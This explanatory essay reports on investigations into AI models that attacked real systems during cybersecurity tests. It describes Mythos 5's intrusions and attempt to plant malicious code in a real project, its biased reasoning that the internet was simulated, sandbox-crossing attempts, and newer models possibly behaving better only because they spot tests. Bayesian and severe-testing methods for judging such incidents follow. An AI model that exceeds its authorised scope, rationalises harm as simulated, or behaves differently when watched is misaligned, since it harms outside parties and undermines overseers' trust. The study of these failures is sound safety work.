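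The text inserted into a replay also never reproduces the original environment perfectly, and in the longer replays another Claude model made up the tool outputs. Replays begin partway through a task, so bad behaviour in them may partly continue what the model had already done. Other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check all of their judgements by hand, so it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. A grader that counts too many actions as harmful will probably do so with and without the added evidence, so the finding that the rate was 45% in both conditions is more reliable than the 45% figure itself.

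Finally, Anthropic used two interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. The first writes a paragraph describing the activity, and the second measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the first tool's description contained a signal that the environment was real. The second tool detected slightly more activity linked to words such as "probably" in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions in the text, against 8.2% in a comparison set). These results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the first tool's descriptions can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats these findings as inconclusive on their own.

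The company says it generally trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than replays or interpretability, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That ranking is slightly odd after July, when relying on written reasoning was the mistake. Replays seem the better guide to the narrower question of whether a stated belief controlled an action, because researchers can change the belief and then observe the action.

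### Two other models, two other explanations

The same tests gave different results for the other two models, although all three incidents came from the same kind of misconfigured test.

An unnamed internal research model at Anthropic lost access to its assigned target when that machine shut down on schedule. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated party's system. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When investigators replayed the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The original decision to stop may therefore have been lucky, and the incident may be less reassuring than the transcript alone makes it look.

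They then varied what the model believed. When they replaced the company's name with an invented one, the model never stood down. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it, a technique called prefilling. The model stood down in 100% of replays when the prefilled text said the situation was real, in none when it said the internet was simulated, and in 14% when the opening was neutral. For this model, the belief did control the action, as in the July reading, but the way it reached the belief was faulty. Fresh instances judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of the real internet, while the model had put the figure at 31% in its own reasoning.

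Prefilling skips the step where the model went wrong, so the 100% shows what the model does once it has concluded that a target is real, but not how often it would reach that conclusion unaided. The 5.5% is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not know how much the same bias carries over from one stretch of ten actions to the next. If each stretch gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If the bias carried over, it might never stop.

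Another replay suggested that the design of the test contributed to the model's behavior. When the investigators told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Without that option, it kept searching for something to attack. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also tried to quit its task but failed because of a fault in the harness.

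Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It stated in its reasoning that the company was real, so a false belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain the attack. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system.

If Opus 4.7 was mistaken about permission, its behaviour should have changed in response to evidence about permission but not evidence about whether the company was real. The results fit this prediction. In unedited replays, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a business registration record, which made the company look more real, left the rate at about 67%. Adding a notice on the company's system that forbade access cut it to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model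 only read and changed nothing. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

These results favour the explanation that the model wrongly believed it was authorised, which is a kind of honest error. The error was also careless. The model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the investigators asked who exactly had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. The incident is consistent with a claim that Opus 4.7 respects limits it recognises, but it contradicts a claim that the model checks for limits before acting.

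### A second incident with Mythos 5

In late July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, but the people who ran the project had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

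AISI was more cautious at first than Anthropic had been. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional. AISI lost little by leaving both questions open in August, and it had nothing to retract when the results came in.

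Those results appeared on 23 October. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly lower than without that section.

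These findings are even harder to explain as a sincere mistake than Anthropic's findings are. They don't quite show that the model knew it was harming someone, because the answers and the attacks come from separate runs. Asking a model about harm directs its attention to harm, a subject it may not raise when working on its own. The investigators found that, depending on the model, the models they tested explicitly considered real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so inattention could still explain many of the other runs.

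Placement may explain why AISI's 16 additions did not stop Mythos 5 when a single line had stopped it in Anthropic's replays. That line appeared in the latest output, right before the model's next step, whereas AISI's additions were inside a long summary. The momentum effect would predict a difference in this direction. Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident also suggest that timing matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack, cut the share of replays in which the attack began from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in 2% of replays, and in 5% when shown explicit evidence that the developers were real. However, the two teams used different wording at different points, so nobody has isolated timing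 as the cause.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the file is no evidence either way. The investigators listed 15 types of invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in those of any other model they tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

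Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks. The comparison between models supports this interpretation, since a lack of ability would not explain why a more capable model argued worse. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence, because the maintainer was in fact real, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good arguments available and less reason to use bad ones.

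### Rebuilding the scenario

Replays only test situations close to a single incident, and their results depend heavily on the starting point. When Anthropic had other models continue from the recorded decision points, the newer Claude Opus 5 declined the harmful step every time in Mythos 5's transcript but almost never in the internal research model's. To learn whether a failure was a one-off or a tendency, investigators have to build new scenarios with the same features and run models through them from the start.

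Anthropic built hacking exercises whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the AISI incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. These figures make it very unlikely that Mythos 5's behaviour in July was a fluke. But they are poor estimates of how often such behaviour would occur in practice, because the AI auditor running Anthropic's scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often customers set impossible tasks.

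Rebuilding also brings back the original ambiguity. In all of Anthropic's harmful runs, the models' reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. A simulated test can't distinguish a model that behaves badly only in simulations from one that convinces itself that everything is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output includes the claim that it is in a simulation. The July incidents strongly support this advice, since Mythos 5 produced the same claim on the real internet. The advice is less convincing when a scenario is so crude that any sensible reader would recognise it as fake.

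Good behaviour is ambiguous too. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often in AISI's scenarios, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at spotting the test. They also left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the original incident, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and they could not be confident in the results.

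In one rebuilt scenario relevant to ordinary customers, Anthropic gave its models software, data and infrastructure tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off workspace). Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. These tasks were deliberately impossible, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in everyday work. But it weakens the argument that the failures were peculiar to hacking exercises, although Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

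### The search for a cause in training

One possible explanation for Mythos 5's biased reasoning is that training rewarded it. If so, it should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic searched the training records and found milder forms in roughly 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's episodes, but the rate did not rise. In a more specific pattern, a model excused reckless or dishonest acts because a website was a mock-up. This was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models, but it became rarer during training.

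The company then took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which had trained from the same midpoint without the extra exercises, averaged about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. The experiment shows that such training reduces the problem but doesn't establish what caused it, and Anthropic reports no single root cause.

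Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the model, and AISI, which ran one of the tests that went wrong. The two organisations shared their findings on the AISI incident with each other. Anthropic's reversal is more credible because it goes against the company's own interest, but its graders could still be inaccurate and its replays unrealistic. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to staff and transcripts for at least eight weeks. In October, AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

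## Dividing the blame between the claim and its assumptions

Few incidents receive as much testing as Mythos 5's intrusions did. Investigators usually have a report, some background knowledge of the system, and one or two test results that favour an explanation without excluding the others. Duhem's schema cannot divide the blame, because it shows only that the claim or at least one of its assumptions is false. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, call this the logical form of the problem. They distinguish it from an epistemic form, in which people know more about some assumptions than others and can therefore justify suspecting a particular one. AI companies nearly always face the epistemic form. They might know that about one customer database in 20 has a wrong label.

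Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is the usual way to apply such knowledge. It takes the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) and gives its probability afterwards (the posterior).

### Bayes' rule over four combinations

Take a claim H, a single auxiliary assumption A, and some evidence E that conflicts with the two together. H and A can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. For any combination C, Bayes' rule is:

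P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(C) is the prior of the combination, and P(E | C) is how probable the evidence would be if that combination held. P(E) is the sum of P(E | C) × P(C) over all four combinations, so dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. The posterior of H is the sum of the posteriors of the two combinations in which H is true, and the posterior of A is the same sum for the two in which A is true.

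If H and A are independent before the evidence arrives, the prior of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities. For instance, the prior for "H true, A false" is P(H) × (1 − P(A)). In Duhem's strict case, H and A together rule out the evidence, so once it arrives, the probability of "both true" drops to zero and the probabilities of the other three combinations sum to 1.

### Prout's hypothesis

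The English chemist William Prout suggested in 1815 that hydrogen is the building block of the other elements, so their atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine did not fit, because chemists had measured its weight as 35.83, not 36. Prout and the chemist Thomas Thomson kept the hypothesis and blamed the measurements.

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used this episode in 1989 to show that Bayes' rule can justify such a choice. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, reports their figures. They gave Prout's hypothesis (H) a prior of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements (A) a prior of 0.6, and obtained posteriors of 0.878 for H and 0.073 for A. The following likelihoods reproduce these posteriors.

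| Combination | Prior | Probability of measuring 35.83 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. Dividing 0.0072 by that total gives 0.878 for H, and dividing 0.0006 by it gives 0.073 for A. The likelihoods are fairly natural. If atomic weights can fall anywhere, each value to two decimal places has about a 1 in 100 chance within any whole unit. If the true weight is 36 and the measurement is a little off, a value near 36 is more probable than that.

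The measurement lowers the probability of H only slightly, because it is almost as likely if H is true as if H is false. The probability of measuring 35.83 is 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008, if H is true and 0.01 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8 for H, compared with 1 to 19 for A.

The result also holds for a somewhat less confident chemist. With a prior of 0.7 for Prout's hypothesis, Howson and Urbach got posteriors of 0.65 for the hypothesis and 0.21 for the measurements. But *The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical of Prout. A sceptic who started at 0.3 would end at 0.26 for the hypothesis and 0.45 for the measurements, and so would have no good reason to blame the measurements alone.

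The modern value for chlorine is about 35.45. The old measurement was therefore inaccurate, as Prout and Thomson suspected, but the true weight is even further from a whole number. So H and A were both false, a combination the calculation gives a probability of only 5%. Improbable things are sometimes true, so this doesn't make the calculation wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the posterior as settling the question.

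### What the rivals could explain

Howson and Urbach followed a 1979 paper by the philosopher Jon Dorling, which used a different example. Astronomers had observed that the moon was slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and his colleagues saw the agreement as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

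One might think that Newton's theory survived because astronomers were so confident in it. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that their confidence played only a small part. His formulas use odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. In this section's notation:

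new odds on H = old odds on H / (1 + r × odds on A)

new odds on A = old odds on A × r × P(not-H)

The quantity r is the share of the rivals' probability held by those that can explain the result with A still true. Dorling put r at about 0.02 for the moon's acceleration, because most serious alternatives to Newton's theory had as much trouble explaining it. With priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption about tides, the theory's probability falls to 0.897 and the assumption's to 0.003.

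He then swapped the priors, giving the theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the assumption fell to 0.067. Nearly all the blame fell on the assumption, even though it had started out more probable, because few rivals to the theory could explain the result if the assumption were true.

As a contrast, Dorling uses Karl Marx's prediction about wages. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall under capitalism, but they rose, as nearly every rival theory would have predicted. Here r is close to 1, so the failed prediction counts heavily against the theory. According to *The Duhem Problem*, Dorling meant his 1979 analysis to attack casual attitudes to refutation. He thought it reasonable to set a refutation aside only under strict conditions, including that no plausible rival could readily explain the result.

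A claim that an agent respects limits usually fails that condition. The obvious rival claim, that the agent sometimes disregards them, would readily explain a wiped database. A company that responds to such a report as astronomers responded to the moon is more confident than its own case justifies.

A session in which an agent deletes nothing is also much weaker evidence than Laplace's apparent success. On Dorling's figures, that success would have raised the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.996, because such precise agreement was improbable unless the theory was true. But most sessions give the agent no occasion to delete anything, so a careless agent would usually pass them too.

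### Strevens's general formula

Dorling's method requires an estimate of how well the rivals explain each result. In 2001, the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a more general treatment, which isolates the effect of learning that H and A are not both true and leaves out any other bearing the evidence has on H. With independent priors, his formula reduces to:

new odds on H = old odds on H × P(not-A)

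Swapping H and A in the formula gives the new odds on A. The probability of each falls more when the other was more probable beforehand, which fits the intuition that we should be more suspicious of the weaker assumption. The formula uses only two priors, so an investigator can apply it without guessing any likelihoods.

Strevens's formula is also Dorling's formula with r set to 1, and the two can give very different answers when r is small. With the swapped priors for the moon, Strevens's formula lowers the probability of the theory from 0.6 to 0.13 and leaves the assumption at 0.78. Dorling's figures for the same priors were 0.56 for the theory and 0.067 for the assumption, which put the blame on the assumption instead of the theory.

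Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks. The formula gives the full posterior of H only if the evidence is exactly as probable when H is true and A is false as when H is false. In Prout's case these probabilities differ, at 0.02 and 0.01. Strevens defended the simplification as an approximation for cases in which the evidence bears on H mainly by refuting the conjunction. This defence is fair for a bare complaint such as "the database is gone", but less convincing once investigators have a log, because its details often favour one explanation over another.

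### The wiped database

On the day the report arrives in the invented case, nobody has checked the label yet. H is the claim that the agent respects limits, with a prior of 0.9. A is the assumption that the label was right, with a prior of 0.95. H and A are independent, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of the report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
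| Respects limits, label right | 0.855 | 0.001 | 0.000855 | 0.02 |
| Respects limits, label wrong | 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.0135 | 0.38 |
| Disregards limits, label right | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| Disregards limits, label wrong | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |

Only the ratios between the four report probabilities affect the posteriors. Dividing all four by 1,000 would change nothing, so the calculation doesn't depend on a careless agent wiping a database in one session out of five. The first row has 0.001 instead of zero because a report can arrive even if the agent respects limits and the label is right. For example, the customer may be mistaken, or a tool may have failed.

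The report lowers the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.40 and that of A from 0.95 to 0.55. H and A are no longer independent, because the falsity of either one could explain the report. If investigators find that the label was wrong, the probability of H rises to 0.84. If they find that it was right, the probability of H falls to 0.04.

Even if the label was wrong, the probability of H stays below 0.9. The report is still more probable from an agent that disregards limits (0.5) than from one that respects them (0.3), because an agent that disregards limits can go wrong in two ways. The odds on H therefore fall from 9 to 5.4. A company that finds a wrong label and says its claim is unaffected overlooks this difference.

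Suppose the label was wrong, and the agent still deletes the database when investigators replay the session with the label corrected. If this result is five times as probable when H is false as when it is true, the odds of H fall from 5.4 to 1.08, and its probability falls to 0.52. The ratio is only five because an agent that respects limits might also delete the database in a replay, for instance by overlooking the corrected label or continuing what it had already started. A second replay with the same outcome would not justify dividing by five again, because any flaw in the setup would affect both replays.

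A report of a deletion can even strengthen the claim. Dorling gives an example from physics, an experiment by Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas that tested whether tiny electric currents inside matter cause magnetism. The measured effect was off by a factor of two, but physicists still took it as strong support because, without such currents, they would not have expected any such effect. In the database case, the log might show that the agent wiped the mislabelled database but spared three correctly labelled ones that were equally in its way. If that restraint is twice as probable from an agent that respects limits as from one that doesn't, the odds rise from 5.4 to 10.8 and H reaches 0.92.

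### Which inputs drive the result

Someone who dislikes the answer can change the inputs. The table below shows how much each input affects the answer by varying one at a time and keeping the others as above.

| Input | Values tried | H after the report | H once the label is found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for H | 0.7, 0.99 | 0.15, 0.88 | 0.58, 0.98 |
| Prior for A | 0.8, 0.99 | 0.68, 0.15 | 0.84, 0.84 |
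| Report if both hold | 0.0001, 0.01 | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Report if only A fails | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.20, 0.56 | 0.64, 0.92 |
| Report if only H fails | 0.02, 0.5 | 0.77, 0.22 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Report if both fail | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.41, 0.38 | 0.90, 0.75 |

Before anyone checks the label, reasonable people could put H almost anywhere between 0.15 and 0.88, so the 0.40 is not very reliable. Checking the label removes three of the six inputs from the calculation, leaving only the prior for H and the ratio of 0.3 to 0.5. Looking up the label will therefore usually settle more than arguing about the likelihoods.

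The prior for A is the easiest input to defend, because the company can sample customers' databases and count the wrong labels. The prior for H is harder to defend. It should come from testing done before the incident and be set by someone who would not lose money if it were low.

Independence is also an input, though it isn't in the table. It would fail if the agent had written the label itself, since an agent that disregards limits might relabel a database to delete it. Suppose such an agent leaves a wrong label 20% of the time, and an agent that respects limits does so 5% of the time. Finding a wrong label then brings the probability of H back up to only 0.57. Investigators should find out who applied the label before they treat the error as an excuse.

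### Explanations nobody listed

Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the hypotheses that someone has written down, so the posteriors add up to 1 even if all of those hypotheses are false. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe this as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting one person to act in another's interest. The scientist is the principal and the calculation is the agent. The calculation assumes that one of the listed models is exactly true, which the scientist does not believe.

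In the database case, the unlisted explanations mostly belong in the 0.001, which has to cover every way the report could arise with H and A both true, including ways nobody has thought of. If the investigators missed some of these and the right figure is 0.05, the probability of H after the report is 0.72, not 0.40. Missing explanations in which H is false, such as an unsuspected way for the agent to disregard limits, would make H seem more probable than it should.

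Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, raises a related objection to Dorling. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, known and unknown. She cites the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to give listed hypotheses fairly low priors, which leaves a good deal of probability for unlisted ones. Dorling allowed for unknown rivals when he estimated r, but nobody can say with much confidence how well an unknown theory would explain the moon's motion.

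Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking the model itself instead of only comparing it with the listed alternatives. To check a model, statisticians simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the simulations resemble the real data, or they test the model on data they did not use to fit it. In Gelman and Shalizi's example from their work on American elections, the first model assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs of the survey responses showed that this model did not fit, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states than in rich ones. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

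An investigator can likewise test the leading explanation of an incident by asking what else should be in the record if that explanation is correct. If chlorine's true atomic weight had been 36, better measurements should have moved towards 36, but they moved away from it. The reason, which nobody in 1815 could have listed, is that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. The two tables missing from the rebuilt database in July 2026 were a similar mismatch, because Prisma's shadow database could not explain their absence.

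A test can show that an explanation is incomplete without identifying what is missing. Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, threw straws onto a sheet of card 3,600 times to measure how often a straw would cut a circle in a long chord. The predicted frequency depends on the straw's length relative to the circle's width. By drawing circles of different sizes on photographs of the throws, they could vary that assumption separately from the others. Theory and experiment agreed reasonably well except when the circle was nearly as wide as the straw was long, where they had to discard many throws. Liu and Adams suspect that the limited size of their photographs caused the discrepancy, but they did not confirm this, and they note that more throws would not remove the discrepancy. If even an experiment with straws can leave a discrepancy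 unexplained, a company should expect the same in some of its incidents and record what it cannot explain.

### Mayo's alternative: severe tests

Mayo's more basic complaint is that the Bayesian calculation does not solve Duhem's problem. Someone who swapped the numbers Dorling gave Newton's theory and the assumption about tides would reach the opposite verdict by the same rule. The calculation shows what a person with particular beliefs should conclude, so the dispute moves to whether those beliefs were justified.

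Critics also say that the inputs are hard to set honestly after the event. Once investigators know that the database is gone, the probability they assign to that fact should be 1, and evidence with a probability of 1 cannot change any posterior. They have to imagine how probable the report would have seemed if they had not received it. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017) quotes Howson, of the Prout example, as concluding that because of this problem the subjective theory "must be accounted a failure" as a foundation for a logic of confirmation. The problem is less serious in practice, because a company can write down its priors and likelihoods for common kinds of report before any arrive, and for each replay before running it.

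In Mayo's alternative, investigators ask whether a test would probably have exposed an error in the claim if there had been one. Passing such a test, called a severe test, justifies some trust in the claim, but passing a test that the claim would have passed even if it were wrong justifies none. Investigators make this judgement from what they know about how the test works, without using priors.

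Mayo distinguishes between having evidence that an assumption is false and merely failing to rule out that it is false. The Bayesian calculation tends to merge the two. Dorling's posterior of 0.003 for the assumption about tides suggests that astronomers had evidence against it. Mayo thinks the moon's acceleration supported only the weaker finding that the assumption might be false, because astronomers had at best weak evidence about tides in either direction. That doubt was enough to stop them from rejecting Newton's theory, but it did not show that tides were responsible.

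On the first day after the database is wiped, the company can say that it cannot rule out a wrong label and that the report therefore does not refute its claim, but it should not say that a wrong label caused the deletion until a severe test supports that. Asking the customer's administrator whether the label looks right is a weak test, because the person who made the mistake may repeat it. A much better test is to compare the label with the hosting company's record of which database served live traffic.

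The agent's behaviour can also be tested severely, and how severe the test is depends partly on the number of replays. Suppose an agent that disregards limits would delete the database in 5% of replays. It would have about a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent replays without a deletion, so 20 clean replays are a poor test. With 100 replays, that chance falls to about 0.6%.

Severe testing does not produce a probability, which a company needs to weigh the risk of leaving the agent running against what would be lost by withdrawing it. It may also be no help when the logs are gone and nobody can run a good test, while a rough prior is still available. In these cases the Bayesian calculation is more useful, provided the company publishes the inputs along with the answer.

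Mayo's approach does not entirely escape Duhem's problem either, because judging a test severe requires assumptions about the test. A hundred clean replays are strong evidence only against faults that a replay can reproduce. If the original deletion depended on a slow network connection that the copy does not have, the agent could pass all hundred replays and still delete the next customer's data.

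## Counting uncertain reports against a claimed failure rate

Suppose the invented company claims that unauthorised deletions occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions. It has a record of 300,000 sessions without a known unauthorised deletion when the report of the wiped database arrives. Whether the record still supports the claim depends on how the company counts this report, which may or may not describe a real violation.

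### The upper bound for a rare failure

A record without failures does not prove that the rate is zero, but it does make high rates hard to believe. Let λ be the true number of failures per session, n the number of sessions, and x = λn the number of failures to expect. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−x). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability is only 5%:

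e^(−x) = 0.05, so x = 3.00

The bound is therefore 3.00/n. For 300,000 sessions it is 3.00/300,000, or 1 in 100,000, so the company just meets its claim.

With one confirmed failure, the relevant probability is that of seeing no more than one:

e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05, so x = 4.74

The bound rises to 4.74/300,000, or 1.58 in 100,000. To bring it back to 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 474,000 sessions in total with no second failure.

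Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that Bayes' rule gives the same bounds if the assessor starts from a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely before any testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* how the two versions differ in meaning. The classical version means that a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing so few failures, while the Bayesian version means that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Only the Bayesian version offers an obvious way to include an uncertain report.

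The claim can still be true when the upper bound is above the claimed rate. One failure in 300,000 sessions is a third of the maximum rate the company claimed. Under the flat prior, that failure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 95% to 80%. The failure is an undercutting defeater because the company can no longer support its claim at the confidence level it chose.

### A report that may be genuine

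Suppose investigators have graded the evidence, applied Bayes' rule, and put the probability that the report describes a genuine violation at 0.4. (The probability that the agent respects limits also came to 0.40 on the day the report arrived, but that is a different quantity.) There is then a 0.6 probability that the record contains no failure and a 0.4 probability that it contains one. Weighting the two cases gives:

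0.6 × e^(−x) + 0.4 × e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05

This simplifies to e^(−x) × (1 + 0.4x) = 0.05, so x is about 3.94 and the bound is 1.31 per 100,000.

| Treatment of the report | Bound per 100,000 sessions | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 1.00 | 95% |
| Counted with probability 0.4 | 1.31 | 89% |
| Counted as a confirmed failure | 1.58 | 80% |

The middle bound is more than 40% of the way from 1.00 to 1.58, which would be about 1.23. This is because a 95% bound depends mostly on the less favourable possibilities, and most of those involve a real failure.

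A long quiet record makes a genuine violation somewhat less likely. The calculation treats the 0.4 as fixed, so investigators should already have accounted for the quiet sessions when they set it. A company with good pre-release evidence could also defend a more favourable prior than the flat one.

The company's claim holds at 95% only if the company excludes the report, so it should publish all three bounds, along with the 0.4 and the reasons for it. Customers who see only the first bound cannot tell that the claim depends on a decision about one disputed incident. A critic who publishes only the last bound leaves out the fact that the violation is unconfirmed.

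### Ten weak reports

The difference between excluding and weighting reports grows as they accumulate. Suppose ten customers report deletions, and investigators give each report a 0.1 probability of being genuine. A reviewer could reasonably close each one as a probable false alarm. But if the reports are independent, the chance that all ten are false is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one is genuine.

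If the company excludes all ten reports, its bound stays at 1.00 per 100,000. If it weights every possible number of genuine reports by its probability, the bound is about 1.78, higher than the bound for one confirmed failure. The company therefore has to keep the reports it closes, along with the probability that each is genuine, and recalculate the bound from all of them.

Reports often share a cause. If all ten deletions appear in logs written by the same new software, and the only doubt is whether that software logs delete commands that were never issued, then the ten reports are either all false, with probability 0.9, or all genuine. The expected number of genuine violations is still one, but the chance of at least one drops from 65% to 10%. The 95% bound rises to about 3.56 per 100,000 because the unfavourable case now contains ten violations.

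Reports with a shared cause also take less work to investigate, since one test of the logging software would settle all ten. Investigators should therefore look for features the reports share, such as a software version, a customer or a reviewer, before multiplying any probabilities.

If the reports are genuine and share a cause, the bound is doubtful, because the formula assumes that failures are independent. Ten deletions caused by one faulty script are in some ways a single failure. The company might reasonably report one cause and ten affected sessions, provided it decides how to count such clusters before it sees which method gives the lower rate.

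Quiet sessions can also depend on each other. If one customer's nightly job accounts for most of the 300,000 sessions, the company has mostly seen the same task succeed repeatedly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when outcomes may be correlated and the earlier evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as successes accumulate. This is because a very long run of successes can also be a sign that each result depends on the one before, which would make the run less informative about the failure rate.

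### Failures nobody notices

The bounds so far assume that someone notices and reports every failure. If customers report only one unauthorised deletion in ten, 300,000 sessions provide only as much evidence as 30,000 fully observed ones. With no reports, the bound is 3.00/30,000, or 10 per 100,000, which is ten times the company's ceiling. One confirmed failure would raise it to about 16 per 100,000. The company would need 3 million sessions with no reports to support its claim.

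Under-reporting makes a system look safer than it is and false reports make it look more dangerous, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, so the company has to estimate each separately. For example, it could plant known deletions in test accounts and count how many its monitoring catches. This test would not show how many deletions customers notice, because a customer may never look for the missing file.

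Sessions in which the failure could not occur cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent had access to a live database in only 30,000 of the company's 300,000 sessions. A rate over all sessions is still correct for the same mix of uses. But a customer who always connects a live database needs the rate for sessions like theirs, and the lack of reported failures in those sessions supports only a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000.

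Anthropic ran into both problems when it searched for intrusions its models had committed during cybersecurity tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026. To save time, it had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

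Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

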